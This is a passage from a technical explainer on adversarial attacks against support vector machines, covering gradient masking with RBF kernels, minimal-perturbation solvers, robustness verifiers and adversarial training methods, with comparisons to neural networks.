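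A second version of the MNIST test limited the total change to 39.2 in L1 and the change to any pixel to 0.3. Under these limits, the success rate for turning a 1 into a 2 fell from 99.5 percent at γ = 0.01 to 30.4 percent at γ = 0.1. For turning a 3 into a 4, it was 34.5 percent even at γ = 0.01, compared with 100 percent without these limits. Some of the resistance in this version therefore comes from the tighter limits rather than from masking.

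### Predicting the failures from the support vectors

Han and Rubinstein also looked for a way to predict an SVM's vulnerability without attacking it. For each support vector of the class under attack, they measure the Euclidean distance to the nearest support vector of the other class. The predictor is the percentage of support vectors for which this distance is at most 2/√γ.

At a distance of 2/√γ, the RBF similarity is e^(−4), or about 0.018. The predictor therefore measures how many support vectors have at least this similarity to one from the other class. If most do, an input leaving one class will soon come under the influence of the other. If few do, there is a gap between the classes where neither has much influence, and descent can fail to cross it.

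The predictor followed the success rate fairly well for turning a 1 into a 2, although in other cases it could be far off. On USPS at γ = 0.06, it was 98.3 percent for turning a 1 into a 0, but only 8 percent of the attacks succeeded. The distances also change with γ, because training picks different support vectors. For the digits 3 and 4, lowering γ from 0.5 first moved the opposing support vectors further apart and then brought them closer together.

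Han and Rubinstein conclude that separated support vectors "lead to more secure models". The two-support-vector example suggests a narrower conclusion. Its support vectors are 2.24 apart, and 2/√γ is 2.83 at γ = 0.5 but 0.89 at γ = 5, so the predictor falls from 100 percent to 0. The boundary is equally close to x in both cases. The predictor estimates whether plain gradient descent will succeed, but a low value does not mean that misclassified inputs are far from x.

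### The gradient quotient

The paper's own improved attack gives the strongest evidence of masking. It applies to one-vs-rest SVMs. If k is the current class and j is the runner-up, the attacker moves against the gradient of the quotient g_k/g_j. By the quotient rule, that gradient is

∇(g_k/g_j) = (g_k/g_j) (∇g_k/g_k − ∇g_j/g_j)

When both scores are positive, the direction depends only on the second bracket, where each gradient is divided by its score. A distant class has a tiny score and gradient, but dividing the gradient by the score restores the class's influence on the direction.

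Suppose each score were a single similarity, with g_k = k(x, s_k) and g_j = k(x, s_j). Dividing each RBF gradient by its similarity leaves −2γ(x − s) for each class. Subtracting class k's result from class j's cancels x and gives the attack direction 2γ(s_j − s_k), which points from s_k to s_j. For the two support vectors in the earlier example, this direction is 2γ(2, 1), and its signs are correct for every γ. Real scores add up many similarities and a constant b, so x cancels only partially.

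The gap g_k − g_j gives the best direction for a linear SVM, but it does not solve the problem for RBF kernels of different widths. Han and Rubinstein point out that both scores and their difference can all fall without the runner-up ever overtaking the top score. In the two-support-vector example, the score is itself a difference between two similarities, and following its gradient led to the wrong corner.

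On ten-class MNIST with γ = 0.5 and C = 10, plain gradient descent succeeded on 24.4 percent of the images against one SVM and 23.7 percent against another. Han and Rubinstein tested the quotient attack on five SVMs with these settings, using 800 images for each, and it succeeded on every image. The average L1 change was about 18, close to the average for the images on which plain descent had worked. They also tried values of γ from 0.01 to 10, and the attack succeeded every time.

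The attack also improved on plain descent against linear SVMs. Both methods succeeded every time, but at C = 1,000 the attack's average L1 change was about 20, compared with about 27 or 28 for plain descent. Plain descent doesn't account for the runner-up class's score, so part of the change it makes is wasted.

The method does not work on a binary SVM, which has only one score. If one class has score g and the other has −g, the quotient is −1 everywhere and its gradient is zero. An attacker could instead split the score into two positive parts, the weighted similarities to class +1 support vectors and those to class −1 support vectors, and add |b| to the first part if b is positive or to the second if b is negative. The quotient of these parts crosses 1 exactly where the score crosses zero, so it would give the attacker a usable gradient. In the two-support-vector example, this gradient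 points along (2, 1) at every γ.

On USPS at γ = 0.5, the quotient attack succeeded on only 71.2 percent of images, though still well above the 38.2 percent for plain descent. Han and Rubinstein found in their logs that the runner-up's score was always negative. When it is, lowering the quotient can widen the gap that the attacker wants to close. With scores of 0.5 and −0.5, for example, raising the first score to 1 lowers the quotient from −1 to −2 but widens the gap from 1 to 1.5.

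The same problem appeared in targeted attacks on MNIST, where the attacker chooses the wrong digit in advance. The RBF SVM's score for 0 was always negative, and few attacks turned other digits into a 0. Han and Rubinstein doubled the success rate by turning the image first into a 6 and then into a 0.

The quotient attack also worked when it was built on a surrogate model. Among RBF SVMs trained on different sets of 10,000 MNIST images, attacks built on one model fooled another between 65.0 and 72.4 percent of the time. A large γ therefore gave limited protection even against an attacker who did not have the target model.

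### Whether a large γ protects an SVM

The ten-class MNIST result suggests that γ = 0.5 did not make those SVMs robust. Plain descent had failed on more than three-quarters of the images, but a better choice of direction made the SVM misclassify all of them, with similar average changes. Most of the apparent protection was gradient masking. Biggio and colleagues had seen a milder form of this in their PDF detector, where the density term let attacks succeed that had stalled at γ = 1.

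Han and Rubinstein write that they are "not suggesting larger γ induces robustness", but they also recommend choosing γ to make RBF SVMs more robust against common attacks. The recommendation is less careful, because it holds only if the attacker keeps using the common attack. An attacker who knows about the defence can search in a different direction.

The two-class results are less certain because the quotient attack does not apply to them. Training an SVM with a different γ also changes the support vectors, their weights and b, which moves the boundary. Some of the drop in success could therefore come from a boundary that is further from the inputs. Success rates for one attack are not enough to separate this effect from masking.

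The mathematics of the RBF kernel gives no reason to expect a larger γ to protect the classifier. The slope of an RBF similarity is at most √(2γ/e), so the slope of the score is at most that value times the sum of the weights. Dividing the size of the score by this maximum slope gives an L2 distance within which the class cannot change. For given scores and weights, this guaranteed distance shrinks as γ grows. In the two-support-vector example, it is 0.58 at γ = 0.5 and 0.06 at γ = 5, while the true distance is 0.76 in both cases.

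More recent work supports the possibility that some RBF SVMs are robust, but not that raising γ makes them so. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked SVMs and related classifiers with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. They report that SVMs with a properly tuned RBF kernel are robust, though they cite an earlier study by Wang that found the opposite. They chose the settings with the best accuracy on clean validation data, so they did not select γ for its effect on attacks.

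Yadav and colleagues also checked for masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the scores of randomly shifted inputs, without using the model's gradient. SPSA is a good test for missing or badly calculated gradients, but it is less useful when the gradient is correct and points in the wrong direction. In the two-support-vector example, SPSA with small shifts would estimate the same slope and take the same wrong step.

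### Solving for the smallest change

Another way to avoid relying on the gradient at the starting point is to write down equations for the nearest misclassified input and solve them. Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, extended their earlier formulas for linear SVMs in this way. For an input x in class +1, they look for the change r that

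minimises ‖r‖₂² subject to g(x + r) ≤ −τ

where τ is a small positive number that makes sure the altered input ends up beyond the boundary. The problem always has a candidate solution, because the attacker can turn x into a training example that the SVM correctly places in the other class. If τ is small enough, that example meets the condition.

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are equations that the smallest change must satisfy. In this case they reduce to

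2r + μ∇g(x + r) = 0

g(x + r) = −τ

with an unknown multiplier μ > 0. The second equation places the altered input just past the boundary. The first requires the change to point directly against the gradient at x + r, where the input ends up. FGSM uses the gradient at x, where it starts.

In the two-support-vector example, the gradient at x turns as γ grows, but the gradient on the boundary line is always perpendicular to that line. For every γ, the solution approaches r = (0.68, 0.34), with an L2 length of 0.76, as τ approaches zero.

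With n features there are n + 1 equations and n + 1 unknowns, or 785 of each for an MNIST image. Su and Li replace μ with its absolute value to drop the condition μ > 0, then use a general-purpose MATLAB solver on the equations. For a linear SVM, the solver found the same changes as their earlier exact formula.

The method fooled linear, polynomial and RBF SVMs that distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST. With τ = 0.00001, it succeeded on all 366 images tested. It also fooled an RBF SVM with γ = 0.001 on all 4,038 images of dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10.

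Su and Li tested the effect of γ by attacking one image of a 1 and one of an 8 at six values from 0.00001 to 0.09. The solver found a successful change each time, and the change looked more like the original digit as γ grew. All six values are below 0.1, the point at which plain descent began to fail at turning 1s into 2s, so the experiment provides little evidence about the range in which masking was most severe.

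A fixed τ can also make the returned change too large when γ is large. In the two-support-vector example with γ = 50, both similarities are tiny near the boundary, and the score falls to −0.00001 only within about 0.48 of the class −1 support vector. The method would therefore return a change of about 1.44, nearly twice the distance to the boundary. A tester could avoid this by choosing τ in proportion to the scores near the boundary.

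Su and Li describe their attack vector as the smallest compared with other methods, but the KKT conditions do not guarantee this. Su and Li acknowledge that the problem may be nonconvex, in which case points other than the smallest change can also satisfy the conditions. Suppose the boundary is a circle around class +1 and the input lies inside it, away from the centre. The line through the input and the centre meets the circle at a near point and a far point. Both satisfy the conditions, so the solver could return the far one.

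A successful change r proves that the SVM makes an error at an L2 distance of ‖r‖₂, but the nearest error may be closer. If the solver finds no such change, this does not prove that the SVM is robust.

### Proving that no attack can succeed

A verifier tries to prove that the predicted class stays the same throughout an allowed region, whatever method an attacker uses. For a binary SVM, it calculates a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and a positive bound proves that the class doesn't change. A verifier is sound if it never declares a vulnerable input robust, and complete if it can also settle every case in which the input is vulnerable. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes has to return "don't know".

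In *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, Ranzato and Zanella (2019) built SAVer, which they believed was the first automatic verifier for SVMs. One of its two techniques, interval arithmetic, replaces each feature with the range of values the attacker can choose and calculates the possible range of each later result. For a linear SVM, the range of the score is exact, so SAVer is sound and complete with two classes. When it finds a vulnerable input, it can construct the altered version directly with the clipped sign step.

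Interval arithmetic loses information with an RBF kernel. In the two-support-vector example, the input is furthest from the class +1 support vector when the second feature is as low as possible, and closest to the class −1 support vector when it is as high as possible. Interval arithmetic calculates the two similarities separately, so it allows both at once. It can therefore prove robustness only for ε below 0.5, although the input is robust up to 0.567. At ε = 0.6 and γ = 5, where FGSM fails, it correctly does not certify the input as robust.

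SAVer's second technique, the reduced affine form, tracks how each intermediate result depends on each feature. It writes each result as the sum of a constant, one term per feature, and a final term that collects all the error from multiplications and exponentials. Effects of the same feature can then partly cancel. In Ranzato and Zanella's example of a polynomial SVM with four support vectors, interval arithmetic gives a score between −9.23 and 12.74, which is too wide a range to prove robustness. The affine form narrows the range to between 0.20 and 3.07, which proves that the input is robust. Neither technique always gives the tighter range, so SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap.

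For more than two classes with one-vs-one voting, SAVer computes the minimum and maximum number of votes each class could receive. If it cannot determine which class a binary SVM votes for, it allows for either. It proves the prediction robust when the winning class's minimum exceeds every other class's maximum. This counting can also lose information, so SAVer is incomplete for multi-class SVMs even with a linear kernel.

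Ranzato and Zanella tested SVMs on the first 100 MNIST test images, excluding any the SVM already misclassified. Using SAVer, they proved the RBF SVM robust on all of them at every L-infinity limit tested, from 0.005 to 0.03. For a polynomial SVM of degree 9, the share of images proven robust fell from 100 percent to 96.7 percent over the same range. These proofs are much stronger evidence than a failed attack because they cover every possible change within the limit. But 0.03 is less than 8 grey levels out of 255, about a tenth of the change in typical FGSM tests on MNIST, and the proofs do not extend to larger changes.

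The paper also compares these figures with published results for neural networks from another verifier, DeepPoly. At 0.03, DeepPoly had proven robustness for about 80 percent of images on an adversarially trained network and 10 percent on an ordinary one. These percentages depend on the verifier's precision as well as the model's robustness. A network may be robust on an image even if DeepPoly can't prove it, so the SVM's advantage could be smaller than it looks.

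SAVer took a few milliseconds per image with interval arithmetic and at most half a second with the affine form. Training on more images reduced the share of test images that it could prove robust. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, but a larger training set also produces more support vectors. Each one adds approximation error, so SAVer may also have become less precise.

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) aims to reduce the number of undecided cases with a verifier called SDVer, which rewrites the SVM as a small neural network. For an RBF kernel, the first hidden layer squares the differences between the input and each support vector, and the second takes the exponentials. SDVer then relaxes the equations that link the layers and penalizes violations of them, using Lagrange multipliers as weights. Any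 choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the margin, so SDVer adjusts them to raise the bound and stops if the bound becomes positive.

Liu and colleagues compared SDVer with SAVer on two pairs of classes from MNIST and two from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The results were identical for linear kernels, as expected, because SAVer is already exact for them. For polynomial kernels, SDVer did as well as SAVer or slightly better. For RBF kernels, it proved more images robust on all four pairs, so some of the images for which SAVer had answered "don't know" were in fact robust.

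To achieve this gain, Liu and colleagues allowed up to 10.35 million adjustments per problem, and they report no advantage in speed. SDVer handles only two classes, and they tested it on just the first 100 images of each test set.

The most recent of these tools, described in *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), is more general. It converts SVMs trained in scikit-learn into the kind of computation graph that describes a neural network. It can then pass the same verification problem to several existing verifiers, so SVMs no longer need a dedicated one.

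The user can also state properties that SAVer does not cover, such as a limit on how much the outputs of two models may differ. Alberti and colleagues also draw attention to preprocessing outside the model, such as rescaling the features. A verifier that ignores it may prove a property of the wrong system. For an RBF SVM, rescaling changes the meaning of both ε and γ, so a proof is informative only if it specifies the units of the attacker's limit.

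## Training SVMs against gradient attacks

Adversarial training replaces each training example with the worst version that the attacker's limit allows. For most models this takes a lot of computation, because the defender has to run an attack on every example throughout training. A linear SVM avoids that computation because the sign step gives the exact worst case.

### The worst-case hinge loss

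Since the sign step lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁ and the hinge loss never falls as the margin shrinks, the largest hinge loss within the L-infinity limit is

max(0, 1 − y g(x) + ε‖w‖₁)

Training against the attack then means minimising

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i) + ε‖w‖₁)

This formula contains no altered inputs. The problem is still convex, so a standard solver can find the best weights. An example now has zero loss only if its margin is at least 1 + ε‖w‖₁. Under an L2 limit, ‖w‖₂ replaces ‖w‖₁.

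The extra term pushes training toward weights that rely on a few strong features. The earlier weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) each give an example a margin of 1, but with ε = 0.2, the worst-case loss is 0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second.

If ε is too large, training produces a useless classifier. Suppose the two classes have the same number of examples and the mean of each feature differs by at most 0.3 between them. At ε = 0.15, the attacker can shift both classes until their means are equal, and then no linear classifier has an average hinge loss below 1. Setting w = 0 gives a loss of exactly 1 and also minimises ‖w‖², so training returns a classifier that ignores its input.

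### An L1 penalty inside or outside the loss

The worst-case loss resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the total loss to keep the weights small. For logistic regression, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training puts the penalty inside the loss, where it fades once the model classifies an example confidently enough. L1 regularisation adds the penalty outside the loss, where it remains however well the model does, so it overstates the damage an attacker can cause.

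With the hinge loss, the inside penalty disappears completely. Take ‖w‖₁ = 3.5 and ε = 0.1, so that the attack lowers each margin by 0.35:

| Margin before the attack | Hinge loss | Worst-case hinge loss | Hinge loss plus 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two penalties are equal for any example with a margin of 1 or less. If no training example exceeds that margin, adversarial training gives the same objective as adding a penalty of nε‖w‖₁ outside the hinge loss, where n is the number of examples. The difference matters most on easy data, where many examples have margins above 1.

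### When regularisation is robustness

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact equivalence between the outside penalty and a different kind of attack. Their attacker has one budget c for the whole training set and can divide it among the examples in any way, as long as the lengths of all the changes add up to at most c. For changes measured in L2, minimising the worst total hinge loss is equivalent to minimising

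c‖w‖₂ + Σ max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i))

For changes measured in L-infinity, the penalty is c‖w‖₁. The result requires that no linear classifier separates the training data.

If the data are not separable, every choice of w and b misclassifies some example. The hinge loss of this example is already positive, so an attacker who uses the whole budget c on it raises the total loss by c‖w‖₂. Dividing the budget among examples can't do better, because a unit of movement raises the total by at most ‖w‖₂ for any example. If the data are separable, some classifiers give every example a margin above 1. The attacker must then use part of the budget to lower an example's margin to 1 before its loss begins to rise, so c‖w‖₂ is only an upper bound on the increase.

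The standard SVM uses ½‖w‖² instead of c‖w‖₂, but Xu and colleagues note that the two are equivalent after a change in the trade-off constant. Matching the slopes of the two penalties at the trained weights gives c = ‖w‖₂/C. For example, if ‖w‖₂ = 5 and C = 1, the SVM is optimal against a total movement of 5, which is an average of 0.0005 per example over 10,000 training examples.

An FGSM attacker has no such shared limit and can change every test input by the full ε. Xu and colleagues consider separate limits for each input too conservative, because such limits allow the worst disturbance to hit every input at once. Their objection is fair for noise, but separate limits correctly describe deliberate evasion, so the theorem does not imply that an ordinary SVM resists FGSM.

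Xu and colleagues mainly use the equivalence to explain why regularised SVMs work well on new data. They treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set, and the penalty limits how much the loss can rise from the training set to the test set.

### Moving an example in feature space

With a nonlinear kernel, there is generally no formula for the worst change to an input. But the score is linear in the kernel's larger feature space, where g(x) = w·φ(x) + b and φ(x) is the image of the input x. A defender can therefore work out how far an input change moves φ(x) and apply the linear argument in that space.

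For any kernel, the squared distance between two images is k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′). With an RBF kernel, the similarity of an input to itself is 1, so a change of L2 length r moves the image by

ρ = √(2 − 2 exp(−γr²))

With an RBF kernel, changing an input by a length of 0.5 moves its image in feature space by 0.48 when γ = 0.5 and by 1.19 when γ = 5. A small change of length r moves the image by about r√(2γ), and no change moves it by more than √2. For an L-infinity limit ε on n features, the defender can use r = ε√n, the length of the longest permitted change. *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine* (2023) also converts limits on the input change into a feature-space radius, and derives bounds on that radius for a general Lp norm.

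A movement of length ρ in feature space can lower the margin by at most ρ‖w‖, which gives the worst-case loss

max(0, 1 − y g(x) + ρ‖w‖)

This is a safe upper bound, but it allows changes that no attacker can make. Every image φ(x) has length 1 and so lies on the surface of a sphere, but a ball around it also contains points inside and outside the sphere. Even on the surface, inputs with n features reach only an n-dimensional part of an infinite-dimensional space.

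Suppose an SVM has one support vector s, of class +1 with weight 1, and b = 0. The score of an input is its similarity to s, which cannot exceed 1. An attacker can't raise the score of a negative example located at s, because that score is already 1. Yet the ball around φ(s) contains (1 + ρ)φ(s), where the score would be 1 + ρ.

This example contradicts a theorem in the appendix of Xu and colleagues' paper, which states that, for RBF-type kernels, the worst case over inputs equals the worst case over the ball. Their proof assumes that images of single inputs come arbitrarily close to every point in the feature space, but only weighted sums of images do. The inequality still holds, and it is enough for a safe bound.

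The bound can be very loose. In the earlier example with two support vectors, the boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.76 from the input for every γ. The feature-space ball guarantees robustness up to 0.54 when γ = 0.5, but only up to 0.05 when γ = 5. Training with the narrower kernel would penalise the SVM for errors that no permitted input can cause.

Training with this bound fails when the allowed changes are too large. Two inputs are never more than √2 apart in feature space, so the scores of a positive and a negative example differ by at most √2‖w‖. If the attacker can lower each margin by ρ‖w‖, both margins can stay positive only when 2ρ is below √2, which requires γr² to be below about 0.288. Above that value, training on two classes of equal size gives w = 0, as in the linear case. For a 3,072-feature CIFAR-10 image and an L-infinity limit of 8/255, r is 1.74, so γ has to be below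 0.095.

### How adv-SVM trains

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, turned this bound into a training method called adv-SVM. They limit the L2 length of the input change, convert the limit to a feature-space radius with the formula above, and minimise

½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σ max(0, 1 − y_i g(x_i) + ρ‖w‖)

The training problem is convex, and solving it doesn't require constructing altered inputs. The remaining difficulty is the size of the training set, because an exact kernel method may need a kernel value for every pair of examples. A set of 200,000 examples has about 20 billion pairs.

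Wu and colleagues avoid this with an existing method called doubly stochastic gradients. At each step it draws random training examples, as ordinary stochastic gradient descent does, and also a random feature, the cosine √2 cos(ω·x + a), where ω and a are random. The product of this cosine at x and at x′ equals the kernel value k(x, x′) on average, so a sum of such cosines can replace the sum over support vectors. The program stores only the random seeds and regenerates the cosines when it needs them.

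Each step adds a term for the new sample and shrinks the coefficients of all earlier terms. Ordinary training with step size η multiplies them by 1 − η. When the hinge loss is positive, adv-SVM multiplies them by

1 − η(1 + ρC/‖w‖)

so the defence consists of extra shrinkage. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the score falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps if the step size diminishes, and at nearly that rate if it is constant.

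Lowering C also shrinks the score function, and Demontis and colleagues had found that it made SVMs more robust to attacks with full knowledge of the model. Wu and colleagues do not report results for an ordinary kernel SVM with C lowered for this purpose. That baseline would help show how much the worst-case term adds beyond plain regularisation.

### Accuracy under attack

Wu and colleagues tested adv-SVM on six two-class problems, two each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MNIST8M, a much larger collection of MNIST-style digits. They compared it with an ordinary RBF SVM trained by doubly stochastic gradients and with an adversarially trained linear SVM that Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2012.

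FGSM and PGD used ε = 8/255, and PGD took ten steps of ε/4. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest L2 change that fools the model. ZOO also looks for a small change, but it estimates slopes by querying the model's scores. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials, with the constant-step version of adv-SVM:

| Data and model | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | ZOO |
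|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, car or truck: ordinary RBF SVM | 75.65 | 65.10 | 63.32 | 47.30 | 52.76 |
| CIFAR-10, car or truck: robust linear SVM | 73.65 | 70.00 | 60.39 | 48.82 | 50.00 |
| CIFAR-10, car or truck: adv-SVM | 75.22 | 74.65 | 66.37 | 51.76 | 54.90 |
| MNIST, 8 or 9: ordinary RBF SVM | 99.70 | 99.09 | 98.08 | 83.36 | 91.43 |
| MNIST, 8 or 9: robust linear SVM | 98.69 | 96.23 | 94.04 | 80.09 | 84.67 |
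| MNIST, 8 or 9: adv-SVM | 99.60 | 99.50 | 98.74 | 89.41 | 93.29 |
| MNIST8M, 0 or 4: ordinary RBF SVM | 99.48 | 98.82 | 97.82 | 89.42 | 91.90 |
| MNIST8M, 0 or 4: robust linear SVM | 98.39 | 97.61 | 98.81 | 87.26 | 88.39 |
| MNIST8M, 0 or 4: adv-SVM | 99.46 | 99.45 | 99.20 | 95.46 | 95.32 |

adv-SVM was more accurate than the ordinary RBF SVM under every attack on all six problems, and it lost less than half a percentage point on unaltered images. Under PGD, however, the gain was only 0.7 to 3.1 points. On cars and trucks, FGSM lowered adv-SVM's accuracy by less than a point, while PGD at the same ε lowered it by almost nine. A defence that looks nearly complete under FGSM can therefore be much weaker under a few smaller steps.

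The ordinary SVM still classified about 98 percent of the digits correctly under PGD, which left little room for improvement. The attack had so little effect because its ε of 8/255 is only about an eighth of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST.

On cars and trucks, adv-SVM took 18.7 minutes to train, the ordinary SVM took 18.0 minutes, and the robust linear SVM took more than 11 hours. Wu and colleagues trained the robust linear SVM with a general-purpose convex solver, so part of the difference comes from the software.

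The attacks are harder to judge because Wu and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the SVM gradients for FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. They say only that attacks designed for neural networks also apply to other models. Differentiating the trained score would have been straightforward, because it is a sum of cosines. They also do not describe any attack adapted to the defence, such as one with many random starting points. Since gradient masking can make an RBF SVM look robust, the accuracies under attack are upper limits on what adv-SVM would achieve against a better attacker.

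The linear baseline gives a more specific reason for doubt, because PGD cannot do more damage to a linear SVM than FGSM on the score does at the same ε. Yet the robust linear SVM's accuracy on cars and trucks was 70.00 percent under FGSM and 60.39 percent under PGD. This gap is too large to come from variation between trials, and it suggests that FGSM did not use the linear SVM's own score gradient or that the two attacks had different limits. On MNIST8M, the robust linear SVM was more accurate under PGD than without an attack, but that difference is small enough to come from variation between trials.

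Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the ordinary SVM still classified 89.42 percent of the MNIST8M images correctly. The paper states no cap on the size of the change, and without one, a working attack of this kind should make the SVM misclassify nearly every image. The search may have stopped early.

Training and testing may also be mismatched. adv-SVM's formula limits the L2 length of the change, while FGSM normally limits the change to each pixel. Wu and colleagues report neither the kernel's γ nor a separate limit for training. If they put 8/255 into the formula as an L2 length, they trained against changes about 55 times shorter than those FGSM can make to a CIFAR-10 image.

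### A sign error in the published version

The AAAI version of Wu and colleagues' paper subtracts ρ‖w‖ inside the hinge loss instead of adding it. The derivation moves each example in the direction that raises its margin, so the formula describes a perturbation that helps the classifier instead of attacking it. The same error weakens the shrinkage in the update rule, which the defence should strengthen. A later version corrects both formulas, and the table above uses its results.

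The accuracies barely changed between versions. On cars and trucks, adv-SVM scored 73.95 percent under FGSM and 65.95 percent under PGD in the published version, compared with 74.65 and 66.37 percent in the corrected one. If the original experiments used the printed update, the worst-case term was reversed, and something else must have caused most of the gain over the ordinary SVM. Alternatively, the original code may have had the correct sign. Comparing the two signs with every other setting fixed would show which explanation is right.

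### Squared loss and an adaptive radius

Later work keeps the feature-space ball but uses it for a different purpose. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, replaced the hinge loss with the squared loss, for which the worst case within a feature-space radius δ is

(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)²

where f is the learned function and ‖f‖ is its norm in feature space. Unlike the worst-case hinge loss, this never switches off for a well-fitted example. Even when f(x) equals y exactly, the example still costs δ²‖f‖².

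Ribeiro and colleagues minimise the total by solving a series of kernel ridge regressions, which are squared-loss problems with a penalty on ‖f‖². They reweight the examples after each solution, and the method usually converges within a few rounds. Each round takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples, so the method suits smaller datasets than adv-SVM does.

The main improvement is in choosing the amount of regularisation. Ribeiro and colleagues prove error bounds for a radius that the user can set without knowing how noisy the data are, and their default radius often performed about as well as ridge regression tuned by cross-validation. This radius can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A real attacker's ε does not shrink when the defender collects more data, so a defender would have to set the radius to match the expected attack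 instead.

The paper's conversion from δ back to an input limit also appears to contain an error for the Gaussian (RBF) kernel. Solving the distance formula for r gives √(ln(2/(2 − δ²))/γ), but the paper prints δ in place of δ². With γ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the printed formula puts the limit of protection at an L2 length of 0.23, but the correct limit is 0.07.

### Penalising the input gradient

Yadav and colleagues object to the feature-space approach itself, which they call "often over-conservative". They train kernel logistic regression, a kernel classifier that uses the logistic loss, and penalise the slope of the score at each training input. For an L-infinity limit they minimise

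Σ ℓ(f(x_i)) + ε Σ ‖∇f(x_i)‖₁ + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where ℓ is the logistic loss and λ sets the strength of ordinary regularisation. The derivation starts from the linear approximation behind FGSM, under which the loss rises by ε times the L1 norm of its input gradient. That gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to the score, multiplied by ∇f. Yadav and colleagues replace the slope with its largest possible size, 1, which makes the problem convex.

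This replacement puts the penalty outside the loss again. For a linear score, ∇f equals w at every input, so the second term becomes nε‖w‖₁. The penalty is therefore the same for confident examples as for uncertain ones, as in the L1 regularisation that Goodfellow and colleagues criticised.

The gradient penalty covers only directions in which an input can move, so it avoids the unreachable points in the feature-space ball. But it relies on the slope at a single point, so it can overestimate or underestimate the distance to the boundary. In the example with two support vectors, where the true L2 distance is 0.76, the slope gives an estimate of 1.06 at γ = 0.5 and 0.19 at γ = 5. The feature-space ball never overestimates the distance.

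An ordinary kernel classifier has one coefficient per training example, but penalising slopes also adds one for every feature of every example. With ten classes, 10,000 images and 784 pixels, the general form has 78.5 million coefficients. Yadav and colleagues show that a more compact form with about 8 million is enough for standard kernels, but it makes the multi-class problem non-convex. The method also requires a twice-differentiable loss and kernel, which rules out the hinge loss and therefore the standard SVM.

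The kernel model was adversarially trained on Fashion-MNIST with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, then compared with other models by the smallest changes that fooled each one on 388 test images. It was the most robust model tested but had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images. The tests did not include adv-SVM, so the claim that feature-space training is too conservative is supported by the mathematics but not by a direct comparison.

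Some of the robustness also comes from the underlying model. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, Gaussian kernel logistic regression without adversarial training kept 73.4 percent accuracy at ε = 40/255, while a Gaussian SVM kept 16.2 percent. The gap may reflect differences in tuning as well as the choice of loss.

Exact adversarial training in the input space is still an open problem for kernel machines. The usual guarantee that the best classifier is a finite sum of kernel terms does not apply to a loss that depends on every point in a region around each example. Yadav and colleagues list an equivalent guarantee for exact robust training as future work.

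## The same attacks on SVMs and neural networks

FGSM and PGD use the same formulas on an SVM and on a neural network. The two models differ in how the attacker obtains the input gradient and how far from the input that gradient remains useful.

A neural network computes its scores in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns max(0, z) for each sum z. The attacker computes the input gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time from the score back to the input.

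A ReLU has a slope of 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. As long as no unit switches, the score of a ReLU network is exactly linear in the input. The network therefore acts as a different linear classifier in each region of the input space, and FGSM takes its signs from the weight vector for the region that contains the input.

| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | The weight vector w | Weighted sum over the support vectors | Backpropagation through the layers |
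| Where the linear approximation is exact | Everywhere | Only at the input itself | Within one patch |
| Direction of the sign step | The same for every input of a class | Varies with the input | Varies from patch to patch |
| Gain from repeated steps | None | Depends on γ and the starting point | Often large |

Repeated steps help against a network because the attacker can correct her direction each time she enters a new patch. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) notes that repeated steps typically expose more severe weaknesses than a single step, which is why researchers treat PGD as the stronger reference attack.

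A single ReLU unit can make FGSM fail. Suppose that moving one feature by δ changes an example's margin to 0.2 − δ + 3 max(0, δ − 0.25). With ε = 0.3, FGSM jumps to δ = 0.3, where the margin is 0.05 and the network is still correct. PGD with steps of 0.05 reaches δ = 0.25 on the way, where the margin is −0.05 and the network is wrong. FGSM would also succeed with ε = 0.25. This can't happen with a linear SVM, because its margin falls steadily as ε grows. If a model's accuracy under attack rises with ε, the attack is missing adversarial examples, because a larger allowed region contains every smaller one.

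### FGSM results from 2014

The logistic regression that failed on 3s and 7s was one of several models that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. They also ran FGSM with ε = 0.25 on classifiers for all ten MNIST digits:

| Model | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

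Softmax regression extends logistic regression to more than two classes. It computes one linear score per class and converts the scores into probabilities. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, so it is also piecewise linear. Confidence here means the probability the model gives to its answer.

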